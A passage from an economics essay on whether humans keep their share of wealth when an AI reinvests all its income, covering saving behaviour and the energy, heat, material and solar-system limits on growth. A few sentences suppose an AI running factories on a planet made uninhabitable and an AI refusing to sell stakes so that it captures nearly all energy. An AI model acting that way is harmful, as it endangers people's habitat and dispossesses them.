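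Neither Norwegian rate exactly matches the saving rate in the doubling formula. The gross rate includes gains that don't protect the human share, because if all asset prices double, every owner becomes twice as rich but nobody's share changes. The net rate leaves out price changes, so it may miss real reinvestment, such as when a firm keeps its profits to build a factory and its stock becomes more valuable as a result.

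That possibility matters because households appear to spend much less of an extra dollar of capital gains than of an extra dollar of dividends, according to two studies cited by Fagereng and colleagues (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi 2019; Baker, Nagel and Wurgler 2007). If AI companies retained nearly all their profits, human shareholders might reinvest most of their income just by not selling, and their d would then be low even if none of them had decided to be frugal.

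However, Fagereng and colleagues also explain why shareholders might start selling. An asset's price can rise because investors accept a lower return on it or because it will pay more in future. In the first case, the owner of a house that has doubled in price receives no more rent than before, so they can't permanently afford to consume more while keeping it. In the second case, the owner is richer and, in their model, sells some assets to consume part of the gain. The flat net saving rate in Norway fits the first case. In an AI boom, prices would rise largely because companies were earning more, which is the second case.

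The records also suggest why differences in saving have received less attention than they might deserve. Between 1995 and 2015, Norwegian household wealth rose from about four times income to about seven. When Fagereng and colleagues recalculated this rise with the same net saving rate at every level of wealth, the ratio followed nearly the same path, but when they removed capital gains, it stayed at four. Two decades of ordinary growth contain too few doublings for modest differences in saving to have much effect, and asset prices rose a lot over that period.

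Carroll and Weil (1994) compared countries and found that high growth tends to come before high saving. They also found that households with predictably faster income growth save more. The simple model implies the reverse for workers, because people who expect to be richer should borrow against their future wages. In an example from Johns Hopkins University, a worker without assets whose wages grow at 2% a year would consume twice their current wage, given a return of 4%, a time preference of 4% and an eta of 2. By the same formula, they would consume four times their wage if it grew at 3%.

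Carroll and Weil suggested that habits might explain the discrepancy, since people take time to get used to a higher income. If so, fast growth would raise the human saving rate. But the fast-growing countries in such comparisons grew by several percent a year, so they are a weak guide to an economy that doubles every year.

### Can people keep up with their incomes?

Spending habits affect how much humanity's share erodes because they change over months and years, regardless of how fast wealth doubles. Suppose people want to consume half their income, but their spending lags by five years, so they consume half of what they earned five years ago. At a return of 3%, the lag makes little difference. They consume 46% of current income, and after ten doublings of the AI's wealth, the ratio of their wealth to the AI's has fallen to 4% of its starting value. If the AI's wealth doubles every year,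 their income from five years ago is so small compared with today's that they consume less than 2% of current income, and the ratio is still at 89% of its starting value after ten doublings.

There is reason to expect such a delay, because people need time to find ways to spend new wealth. A family that now consumes $100,000 a year and always reinvests 74% of its income would be consuming about $17 million a year after ten doublings of the AI's wealth. If those doublings took two centuries, the family's descendants could grow up with each new standard of living, but if they took ten months, the same people would have to decide what to buy and find time to enjoy it.

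The delay might be much shorter if people delegate their spending. An AI system could plan a family's houses, journeys and parties as fast as the money came in, and a government can commit a large budget in an afternoon. People might also pay for things that take up none of their own time, such as monuments, vast wildlife reserves or large numbers of new minds leading good lives, so their limited attention wouldn't limit how much they could spend. Some of these would still use up energy and machines that could have been reinvested.

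People may eventually have all they want. Representing this with a high eta in the Ramsey model makes them save less, because someone who expects to be a thousand times richer, and to get almost nothing from extra consumption then, has little reason to go without today. At eta = 3, an owner facing very high returns consumes two thirds of their income, and that share approaches 100% as eta rises further.

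Satiation preserves the human share only if consumption reaches a ceiling and people reinvest whatever is left over. The ceiling gives them no reason to reinvest, and a person who already has everything they want could just as well give the surplus away, let a company waste it or stop caring how it is invested. The surplus would probably stay invested by default, but the human share would then depend on people continuing to leave it there.

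There is little sign of a ceiling on consumption so far. The richest Norwegian households consume roughly the same fraction of their income as the median household, at least by the net measure. Chetty's evidence on working hours also shows little sign of a ceiling. Accounting for the fall in hours over the past century raises his estimates only somewhat, and not above 2.

Rivalry is a better reason to expect high human saving. People who want wealth for influence over others or over the future have no natural point at which to stop accumulating it, and consumption leaves them with less. Two earlier arguments support this: Binder's point that aggressive investors soon overtake the rest, and the model in which households save to command more AI labour. A high return strengthens both, because a year of extra consumption then reduces a person's future position by much more.

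But people also compete by spending. A family that builds a larger palace because its neighbours did uses up steel and energy, and if everyone does this, consumption can keep pace with income however rich they get. Countries that compete through armies rather than factories face the same problem, because missiles can't be used to make more missiles.

Competition for things in fixed supply is less damaging. When one person pays a fortune for a house on a particular beach, the money goes to the seller. If the seller is human and reinvests it, total human wealth doesn't change. Humans would lose the money only if the AI were the seller. So some of what looks like consumption for a single family isn't consumption for humanity as a whole. The more that rich people's spending shifts towards scarce land, old paintings and other people's attention, the lower the human d will be.

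Nobody, including me, can predict with much confidence how people would spend their new income, but the speed of growth matters. If the AI's wealth doubled every 20 years, people would have plenty of time to develop new needs as their incomes rose, as they did in the twentieth century. If it doubled every month, even people eager to spend would have trouble keeping up for the first few doublings. The assumption that people consume a constant fraction of income is therefore most doubtful when growth is fastest.

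### Extrapolating from a return of 3%

Comparing rich and poor Norwegians shows what people may do with more wealth, but little about what they do when the return is higher, because both groups face broadly similar returns. Consuming a fraction of income and consuming a fraction of wealth look much alike at a single return, and differ visibly only when the return changes.

Suppose that households earn a 3% return and save 7% of their income, as the typical Norwegian household does by the net measure. They may save 7% whatever happens. Or they may follow the Ramsey rule with a time preference only slightly below 3%, and save little because the return barely compensates them for waiting. The table shows what each possibility implies at higher returns. The Ramsey rows use the time preference that makes households save 7% at a 3% return.

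| How households decide | Saving rate at a 10% return | Saving rate if the AI's wealth doubles yearly | Starting ratio kept after ten yearly doublings of the AI's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save 7% of income | 7% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Ramsey rule, eta = 3 | 25% | 32% | 0.9% |
| Ramsey rule, eta = 1.35 | 54% | 71% | 14% |
| Ramsey rule, eta = 1 | 72% | 96% | 76% |

All four rows fit the same observation today. If humans started with 99% of all wealth, they would end up with about 14% in the first row and almost 99% in the last. Havranek's review favours the second row, because it concerns how people respond to changes in the return. But the studies it reviews mostly used changes of a few percentage points. People who ignore an extra point of interest might take seriously an offer to double their money in a year, and studies of small changes can't rule this out.

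The rows differ a good deal at a return of 10%, well before growth becomes explosive. If AI raised ordinary investors' returns to that level for several years, economists could see whether households saved 7%, a quarter or most of their income.

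## How many doublings the Earth allows

In the earlier example, humans start with 99% of all wealth and consume half their income. They still own 93% after the economy doubles three times, but only 10% after thirteen doublings. The Earth's limits allow somewhere between three and thirteen doublings. Doublings are easiest to count in energy use, because every factory, vehicle and computer needs energy, and physics caps both the sunlight that reaches the planet and the heat that can leave it.

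According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7% more than the year before. That is an average of 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts, and all the counts below start from this figure. Binder starts from an older figure of 18 TW, which would add only 0.08 of a doubling to each count.

Energy use reaches 100 TW after 2.4 doublings, a roughly fivefold increase, which is slightly less than the sixfold growth of the past 75 years. It reaches 1,000 TW after 5.7 doublings. Binder estimates that solar panels on all of the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, a level energy use would reach after 8.3 doublings. About 174,000 TW of sunlight hits the planet, and energy use would match that after 13.2 doublings.

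### How much sunlight people could collect

Binder's estimate of 6,000 TW assumes thin plastic panels designed to last only a year. At a sunny site, about 200 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre, averaged over day and night, and the panels deliver a fifth of that as electricity. At 40 watts per square metre, generating 19 TW would take 475,000 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Spain. The 6,000 TW estimate, which covers all land, is generous because it assumes Antarctica is as sunny as a desert. But floating panels on all the oceans would add 1.8 doublings, and ideal cells of the same type would add another 0.9 by converting 46% of sunlight instead of Binder's 25%.

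These terawatts are electricity, whereas most of today's 19 TW is fuel. The Energy Institute's review estimates that two-thirds of world energy supply is wasted as heat, and Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* attributes a similar loss to burning fossil fuels. An economy that ran on solar electricity could avoid much of this waste, so useful energy could double up to 1.6 more times than total energy supply.

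Few people would want solar panels on every farm, forest and city. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses a much stricter estimate by Deng and colleagues, who allowed for other uses of land. They put the limit for solar, wind, hydropower and biomass together at 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, or 23 to 114 TW. That leaves between 0.3 and 2.6 doublings. Even 114 TW is only about a fiftieth of Binder's figure, a gap of 5.7 doublings, and nearly all of the gap comes from how much land people are willing to give up. If the economy doubled every year or two, people would be under enormous pressure to give up more, because the owner of a field could earn far more from panels than from wheat.

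### Heat

Fusion would avoid the competition for land, and seawater contains plentiful deuterium to fuel it. But almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (Cowern and Ahn, 2008) distinguishes energy sources by whether this heat is new to the climate. Fission, fusion, fossil fuels and geothermal plants add heat, whereas wind, waves and sunlight are flows of energy already in the climate system. Power beamed from solar panels in orbit also adds heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

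An extra watt for every square metre of the Earth's surface is 510 TW, or 4.7 doublings from today. Present energy use releases only about 0.04 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases add 2.7, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a study of how growing energy use would affect Earth-like planets. They calculate the warming by setting the energy that arrives equal to the energy that leaves. A warmer surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so if energy use adds Q watts per square metre:

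warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs, in watts per square metre. Each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by 0.3 °C. Balbi and Lingam expect the true warming to be larger, because the formula leaves out changes in the climate that would trap more heat. *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (2024) instead uses 0.75 °C, a typical value from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. At that rate, 10,000 TW would warm the planet by about 15 °C, compared with just under 6 °C by the formula.

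The two methods' warming estimates differ by a factor of 2.5, which shifts the limit by only 1.3 doublings. After seven doublings of energy use, all from sources that add heat, the two methods give 1.4 °C and 3.6 °C of warming. After nine, they give 5.6 °C and 14 °C. Two doublings can therefore turn a climate problem roughly like today's into one that threatens most large animals.

The limit on acceptable warming is partly a matter of judgment. Hein and Rudelle conservatively estimate that the economy would stop growing at 7 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, because heat stress would make some regions barely habitable. They set aside 2 °C to 5 °C for greenhouse gases, which leaves 2 °C to 5 °C for waste heat. Their climate model gives 0.33 °C of warming per watt per square metre, which allows about 3,100 to 7,600 TW of waste heat, or 7.3 to 8.7 doublings. At 0.75 °C, the range falls to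 between 6.2 and 7.5 doublings. Hein and Rudelle also consider a limit of 10 °C, but the extra three degrees adds only 0.7 of a doubling in their most favourable case.

Older estimates are similar. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) recounts that Sebastian von Hoerner suggested in 1975 limiting direct heating to about 1 °C. He calculated that energy use would reach that limit at 2,100 TW, which is 6.8 doublings from today's level. He expected this to happen around 2050, because energy use in western economies was then growing by 7% a year. Worldwide growth has since been about 2% a year, so his date was much too early, but his 2,100 TW figure still looks reasonable.

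All of these limits assume that somebody cares about keeping the Earth habitable. Balbi and Lingam consider two temperature thresholds. A rise of 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse, and at a rise of 42 °C the planet could start losing its water. By their formula, energy use reaches the lower threshold after 9.1 doublings and the higher one after 12.2. An AI system whose goals did not include preserving life might run its factories on a much hotter planet. If people did not set the rules, it would have about three more doublings than they would allow.

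Some technologies could also allow more energy use for the same warming. A fusion plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would produce three watts of heat for every watt it delivered. Solar panels in orbit leave most of their conversion losses in space, so beaming their power to Earth could allow up to 1.6 more doublings of electricity than such a plant for the same warming. A sunshade in space that blocked a tenth of incoming sunlight would offset the heat from about 12,000 TW, or 9.3 doublings, though it would also dim the light for crops and for solar panels on the ground.

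### Solar panels can warm the planet too

Hein and Rudelle assume that solar power collected on the ground adds no heat. This is almost true at today's scale. Sunlight that falls on a roof becomes heat whether or not it first runs a washing machine. But a dark panel also absorbs light that the ground beneath it would have reflected back to space, and Balbi and Lingam include this in their calculation. For each square metre of panel:

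extra heat = sunlight × (reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel)

Suppose the world's land reflects 25% of sunlight on average, and panels that reflect only 10% cover all of it. With 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, each square metre of panel would absorb 30 extra watts and deliver 40 watts of electricity. Together the panels would add about 4,500 TW of heat, which would warm the planet by 2.6 °C to 6.6 °C. On these assumptions, generating Binder's 6,000 TW would use up most or all of Hein and Rudelle's heat allowance. Real reflectivities vary a lot, so panels on pale desert would add more heat than this, and panels on dark forest or open ocean might add almost none. Engineers could also reduce the heat by making panels reflect the infrared light they can't convert, or offset it by brightening other surfaces.

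If perfectly black panels absorbed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, including the 30% that the planet now reflects, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a temperature rise of about 27 °C. So people who wanted to keep living here would never approach the energy supply limit of 13.2 doublings.

### Murphy's boiling point

The best-known version of the heat argument is Thomas Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022), a comment in *Nature Physics*. Murphy, a physicist, starts with energy use of 18 TW and assumes it grows by 2.3% a year, a convenient rate because it multiplies energy use by ten each century. Energy use then reaches about 100 TW in 2100 and 1,000 TW in 2200, and in just over 400 years it exceeds all the sunlight that hits the Earth.

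He then adds this growing output to absorbed sunlight and calculates how hot the Earth must be to radiate the total away. Waste heat is now about four orders of magnitude smaller than absorbed sunlight, but the two become equal after roughly 400 years, and the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water soon afterwards. Putting his numbers into his equation gives a power of about 264,000 TW when the surface reaches boiling point, 13.8 doublings from today.

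The oceans would boil after 13.8 doublings at any growth rate, but the rate determines how long those doublings take. If the economy grew ten times as fast as assumed, they would take about four decades instead of 400 years.

Murphy uses the calculation to show how absurd it is to extrapolate growth, and he explicitly says it isn't a prediction. He expects energy use to peak, perhaps within decades, long before waste heat matters, because past growth relied on a growing population and a one-time supply of fossil fuels. Neither reason applies well to an economy in which machines build more machines and solar panels. His physics would still apply, though the Earth would become uninhabitable several doublings before the oceans boiled.

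### Metals and ores

A solar economy also needs materials. In a later part of the series that began with *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lists what his short-lived panels, their cables and their batteries would require. He compares the totals with known reserves, meaning deposits that miners could profitably extract today. Dividing reserves by the mass needed per terawatt shows when each would run out:

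| Element | Power system that would use up known reserves | Doublings of energy use from today |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 61 TW | 1.7 |
| Iodine | 69 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.8 |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |
| Lead | 1,600 TW | 6.4 |
| Iron | 3,200 TW | 7.4 |

The earliest shortages are probably the easiest to get around. Only the panel's light-absorbing layer uses caesium, and Binder thinks other designs could do without it. Seawater contains far more iodine than the reserves on land, though extracting it costs more. Tin and nickel reserves would run out several doublings later. Known nickel resources, which include deposits that aren't yet profitable to mine, are at least two and a half times the reserves, and loose nodules on the Pacific floor hold roughly another 270 million tonnes.

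Copper looks more difficult. Binder writes that it would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, but his own table suggests that this is too optimistic. The 1.5 billion tonnes of copper resources he lists would run out at about 1,700 TW, when panels would cover a little over a quarter of the land. His claim fits a larger estimate of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which includes undiscovered copper. All of these figures leave out the copper in the rest of the economy, such as in motors and buildings.

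Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so a copper shortage would make motors and transformers bulkier but wouldn't end growth.

The masses in Binder's table are for building the system once. Panels that last a year need replacing every year, so a finished system of 6,000 TW would have to recycle nearly all of its metal. If it lost 5% of its copper at each replacement, it would lose more than 5 billion tonnes in about twenty years. An economy near saturation would have a strong incentive to build panels that last longer.

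A metal gets more expensive long before it runs out. Miners take the richest ores first, and when the metal content of the ore halves, they have to dig up and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal. The average copper ore fell from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that building ten times today's stock of capital would push miners down to ores of about 0.15%, and that a tonne of copper would then take 3.3 times as much mining equipment.

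The energy needed to extract scarce metals might jump at lower ore grades. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that metals such as copper occur either in separate mineral grains, which mills can sort from the rock, or as single atoms inside ordinary silicates. Below about 0.1% copper, miners would have to break down the rock chemically, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium don't have this jump.

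Over the first few doublings, falling ore grades would hardly slow the economy. Mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, and Binder calculates that the decline in ore grades would lower the maximum growth rate by about 0.02 a year, from 0.79. That is probably an overestimate, since the calculation assumes manufacturers never switch to cheaper materials.

### Oil, and why speed matters for fuel

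Oil is a more serious constraint than any metal, at least for an economy that keeps today's production methods. People have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels and could recover roughly 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into building the capital that exists today. Doubling that capital would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. Increasing it fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than remains unless oil shale becomes usable. Oil would therefore run out between 1 and 2.3 doublings of the capital stock. Natural gas would last about three doublings. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

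Growth could continue after two doublings, because factories can turn gas or coal into liquid fuel and electricity can replace most uses of oil. Binder finds that an economy powered entirely by electricity would grow more slowly than one running on fossil fuels, at least with current technology, but could still grow very fast.

Metals, fuels and sunlight limit growth in different ways. Metals mostly stay in use once someone has mined them, so what matters is the size of the finished economy. Burned fuel is gone, so what matters is how much the economy burns on the way. Sunlight never runs out on any relevant timescale, but nobody can collect it faster than it arrives. The planet's ability to shed heat is similar, in that a given level of energy use leads to a given temperature, however long the economy stays there. (The oceans take time to warm, though, so a very fast boom could overshoot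 the limit before anyone felt the full effect.)

The number of doublings that fuel allows depends on how fast the economy grows, unlike the number allowed by sunlight or heat. Suppose the world has enough fuel for 100 years at today's rate of use. If energy use grows continuously at 2.3% a year, the fuel lasts for 1.7 doublings. If energy use doubles every year, the fuel lasts for 6.1 doublings, because the economy spends less time at each size and so burns less fuel there.

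The heat limit would probably end growth on Earth after six to nine doublings of energy use, if people want to keep the planet habitable and are willing to give up a lot of land or build fusion plants. If they refuse to give up land and fusion doesn't work, growth could end after two or three. If wealth grew in step with energy use, the humans who consume half their income would own 69% of all wealth after six doublings and 35% after nine. Their share would fall below half after 7.6 doublings, which is within the range of six to nine, so we can't tell from the Earth's limits alone whether humans would keep a majority.

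| Limit | Energy use | Doublings from 19 TW | What could relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable oil | Depends on the fuel mix | 1 to 2.3 (of the capital stock) | Electricity; liquid fuel from gas or coal |
| Caesium and iodine reserves | 61 to 69 TW | 1.7 to 1.9 | Panels without caesium; iodine from seawater |
| Renewables that leave room for other land uses | 23 to 114 TW | 0.3 to 2.6 | More land; panels at sea; fusion or power from orbit |
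| One watt of added heat per square metre | 510 TW | 4.7 | A warning level that people could choose to pass |
| Tin and nickel reserves | 480 to 540 TW | 4.7 to 4.8 | Poorer ores; seabed nickel; other panel and battery designs |
| Copper reserves | 1,100 TW | 5.9 | Aluminium; poorer ores; recycling |
| 2 °C to 5 °C of warming from waste heat | 1,400 to 7,600 TW | 6.2 to 8.7 | Ground-based solar; sunshades; tolerance of a hotter planet |
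| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 TW | 8.3 | Panels at sea; more efficient cells |
| All sunlight that reaches the planet | 174,000 TW | 13.2 | Energy from fusion or from space, if the heat can be removed |

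## How many more the solar system allows, and whether output can outgrow energy

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 20 trillion times the 19 TW that people use today. Energy use would match that after 44.2 doublings. Matching all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, would take 31 fewer. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) gives a similar limit of about 43 doublings, or 3,000 years of growth at 1% a year from 20 TW. Growth could continue at other stars, though distance would slow it.

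Fusion would not raise the ceiling for long. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes Murphy's point that any energy source exceeding this ceiling would have to outshine the Sun.

The count changes relatively little even under very different assumptions. People who captured only 1% of the Sun's output would still have 37.5 doublings, and losing two thirds of that energy in conversion would reduce the count by another 1.6. The heat limit on Earth depended on how much warming people would tolerate, but collectors in space can radiate their heat away without warming the places where people live.

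Humans can consume much less of their income if they want to keep most of the wealth through this many doublings. Suppose again that humans start with 99% of all wealth, that the AI reinvests everything, and that wealth grows in step with energy use. Humans can consume up to 45% of their income and keep a majority through nine doublings of the economy. They can consume only about 13% if they are to keep it through 44, or 15% if the swarm captures 1% of the sunlight. If they consume half their income, they have about two millionths of all wealth after 44 doublings, even though their wealth has grown 45 million times.

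### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to capture most of the Sun's output. The paper addresses why we see no aliens, and argues that a civilisation with the energy of one star could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Its design is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. Since the collectors don't have to hold each other up, each can be a lightweight mirror that focuses sunlight on a heat engine or solar cell.

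The material would come from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts is more likely, so their plan has a lot of mass to spare.

They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and make four further assumptions. A third of the sunlight the collectors catch becomes usable energy at the planet. A tenth of that energy launches material into space, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half of the material is suitable for collectors. Finally, each batch takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit. The new collectors then send back power to launch more material.

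On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The delay comes from the five-year wait before a new collector starts to contribute, not from a lack of energy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, one square kilometre of collectors near Mercury provides enough power in a year to launch the material for nearly 140 more. They argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works, because exponential growth needs only a few rounds of mining and building to dismantle the planet.

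By the end, a substantial fraction of the Sun's power would be arriving at one small planet, Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all of the Sun's output turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and most of Mercury's own minerals melt near 2,000.

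If the builders keep the surface below 2,000 kelvin and each joule spent lifting material leaves another joule of heat behind, as the essay assumes, removing the whole planet would take about 850 years. It would take nine times as long if all the energy not used for launching in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan turned into heat on the surface.

The easiest solution is to launch less material. Collectors a hundred times lighter, about as heavy as an iron sheet five thousandths of a millimetre thick, would require only 1% of Mercury, which could be lifted in about 14 years under the same heat limit. The essay also suggests moving on to asteroids once Mercury gets too hot, since they are scattered and cool more easily. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, enough for very thin collectors but not for half-millimetre ones.

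The objection is therefore much stronger against the 31-year timetable than against the 44 doublings. Heat could delay the swarm by decades or centuries, but the delay would not change the Sun's output. Both sides also assume that machines can mine, refine and build without human help. That is a large assumption, though anyone who expects AI to automate the economy on Earth has already made most of it.

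The plan's first square kilometre of panels would deliver about 3 gigawatts, roughly a six-thousandth of the energy people use today, yet almost everything built later in the solar system could grow out of it. If any owner can buy a stake, the loss-per-doubling formula applies as before. If an AI system builds the first panels and refuses to sell stakes, it could end up with nearly all the energy even if humans on Earth consume nothing. Equal access to the first stages of the project would then matter more to the human share than how much humans save.

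### More output from the same energy

Output can grow faster than energy use if people produce more with each joule. The doublings in energy use and in output per joule add together, so if energy use doubles 44 times and output per joule doubles five times, output doubles 49 times.

Computing has the most obvious room for improvement. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much is left in CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all of today's chips. They added up the two main costs of an arithmetic operation, which are switching transistors and charging the wires between them. (They found that current leaking through idle transistors would be negligible.)

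Landauer's principle sets a lower limit on the energy needed for switching. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives this as 2.8 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A real transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times more to store a bit reliably, and Ho and colleagues allowed for between 30 and 3,000 switches per operation on 4-bit numbers. The energy the wires use depends on their length and on the voltage, which Ho and colleagues thought might fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

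They drew values at random from all these ranges and reached a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, or 7.7 doublings. The standard deviation is about 2.3 doublings. At the rate of progress they cite, one doubling every 2.7 years, chip designers would have achieved about one of these doublings since 2023.

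A different technology might go further. If a 4-bit operation took only 30 switches and each switch used no more than Landauer's minimum energy, computers could do about 500,000 times as many operations per joule as the H100, or 19 more doublings. Such a machine would make constant errors, so 19 is an upper limit.

The ceiling also applies only to computers that erase information. If a computer's steps are logically reversible, meaning their inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs, Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy they use. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out because they would require a very different kind of chip. Nobody knows how much useful work these machines could do with little energy, and this is the largest gap in any estimate of how far computing can outgrow energy.

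Colder computers would help too, since Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature. At 30 kelvin a computer could erase ten times as many bits per joule as it could at 300 kelvin, which adds 3.3 doublings. But cold surfaces radiate very little heat. To radiate the Sun's entire output at 30 kelvin, the swarm would need as much surface as a sphere nearly six times as wide as Neptune's orbit.

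Most other machines have far less room to improve. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who is sceptical of explosive growth, notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric pumps and motors are already about 90% efficient and that the best solar panels exceed 40%. A perfect motor would add only 0.15 doublings of efficiency, and a perfect panel at most 1.3.

Vinding's figures are limits on how efficiently machines can convert energy, not on how little energy people need to get what they want. A motor can't be more than 100% efficient, but a lighter vehicle takes less energy to move. A video call may replace the journey altogether, though people can't replace many other things this way.

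Suppose that half of all energy runs computers and the other half runs motors, and that every unit of output needs computation and mechanical work in the same proportion as today. If chips become 207 times as efficient and motors go from 90% to 100% efficiency, the energy needed for a unit of output falls by 55%, so output per unit of energy rises by only 1.1 doublings. Computers then use about half a percent of all energy, so improving them further saves almost nothing. Output per unit of energy could rise by the full 7.7 doublings only if nearly everything people bought were computation.

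The number of doublings left also depends on how much energy each worker uses. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) suggests that physical limits allow seven orders of magnitude more workers, or three to four if each has amenities that use as much energy as an average person does today. The difference is 10 to 13 doublings. An economy of AI workers with no houses or cars could therefore produce far more from the same energy than an economy of people, provided someone wanted what the AI workers produced.

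### Can value outgrow matter?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2009 that "Economics is about value, not matter." A beautiful design, for example, doesn't need more material than an ugly one. He thinks that once virtual reality is good enough, everyone could run their own simulated utopia, and the economy could keep growing without using more atoms.

He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared economic growth with the number of atoms available. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Hanson as saying that an economy that doubles every 15 years would be 10^200 times its present size after ten thousand years. The solar system has about 10^57 atoms and the galaxy about 10^70, so even if the economy used the whole galaxy, each atom would have to support an economy equivalent to 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

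Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a version of this argument with slower growth in *This Can't Go On*. If the economy grew 2% a year, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years, and every atom in the galaxy would have to support several of today's world economies. He also calculates that 250 doublings, at any speed, would make the economy grow by a factor of more than 10,000 times the number of atoms in the galaxy.

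Caplan replied on Econlib with a thought experiment. He imagined a universe containing one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever that person thinks happens, and asked why we shouldn't say that their standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. One of his readers answered that we are limited creatures, and that even a god's improvements to such a world would eventually bring diminishing returns.

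Karnofsky took up the same objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, then a whole year of such seconds, and then a person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2% a year would overtake even this within about 10,000 years. (He overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold, but correcting this removes only 3.3 doublings.) He concedes that the argument "was never meant to be a mathematical proof", and adds that if people did learn to arrange matter so well, they would probably approach the limit quickly rather than improve by 2% a year for millennia.

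For the solar system alone, the limit depends almost entirely on how much value we think an atom can support. An economy the size of today's world economy for every atom would take 189 doublings. One person at today's standard of living per atom would take 156, or 63 if each person needs 10^28 atoms, roughly the number in a human body. One of Karnofsky's perfect years per atom would take 214.

These limits are less strict than the one set by the Sun's output. An economy confined to the solar system can't keep using more power than its energy sources provide, because energy is conserved, so a prediction of 250 doublings of energy use is false. Physics doesn't rule out 250 doublings of value, since no physical law fixes the value of an atom, but they are very hard to believe.

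The atom counts also leave out energy, so they are much too high. Even at the lowest of these limits, 10^29 people in the solar system, the Sun would provide only 0.004 watts per person, and a human body needs about 100 watts. At one world economy per atom, each person's share of the Sun's energy would be enough to erase one bit at room temperature every 2.4 trillion years. Reversible computers might use less energy, but people whose thoughts involve any ordinary, irreversible computation would run out of energy long before they ran out of atoms.

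Computation would set a stricter limit on virtual worlds. The physicist Seth Lloyd, whom Vinding quotes, calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10^51 operations a second, some forty orders of magnitude more than an ordinary computer. That gap is about 133 doublings, and this limit does rest on physics. But it limits the economy only if more value always requires more computation, which Caplan could also deny.

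### Which doublings dilute an owner's share

Before saturation, an owner loses share because others build new factories and collectors faster. Suppose the swarm is complete, and humans and an AI each own half. Any new collector would only shade an old one, so energy use has stopped growing. But engineers keep finding better uses for the same energy, until output has doubled ten more times, to 1,024 times its level at saturation.

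If the new methods are free for everyone to use, both owners' incomes rise 1,024 times and humans still own half of everything. They can consume all of their income, apart from what they need to replace worn-out collectors, without losing any share. The AI may want to reinvest, but the only collectors it can buy are the ones humans already own. (It could also store energy for later, which would make it richer in the future without reducing the humans' half of the supply.)

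Humans lose share in this economy only if they sell collectors, so their loss depends on how long they overspend, not on how many times output doubles. If a collector costs 20 times its yearly income and humans spend 10% more than they earn, they have to sell 0.5% of their collectors each year. Humans still own 47.6% of the swarm at the end if the ten doublings of output take 10 years, and about 30% if they take 100 years.

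The result is very different if the new methods are property. In one such case, owners have to pay for every improvement by reinvesting income, designs earn all the income and energy earns none, and humans still consume half of their income. The loss-per-doubling formula then applies to output just as it did to collectors. After ten more doublings, humans own 2.2% of all wealth instead of 50%.

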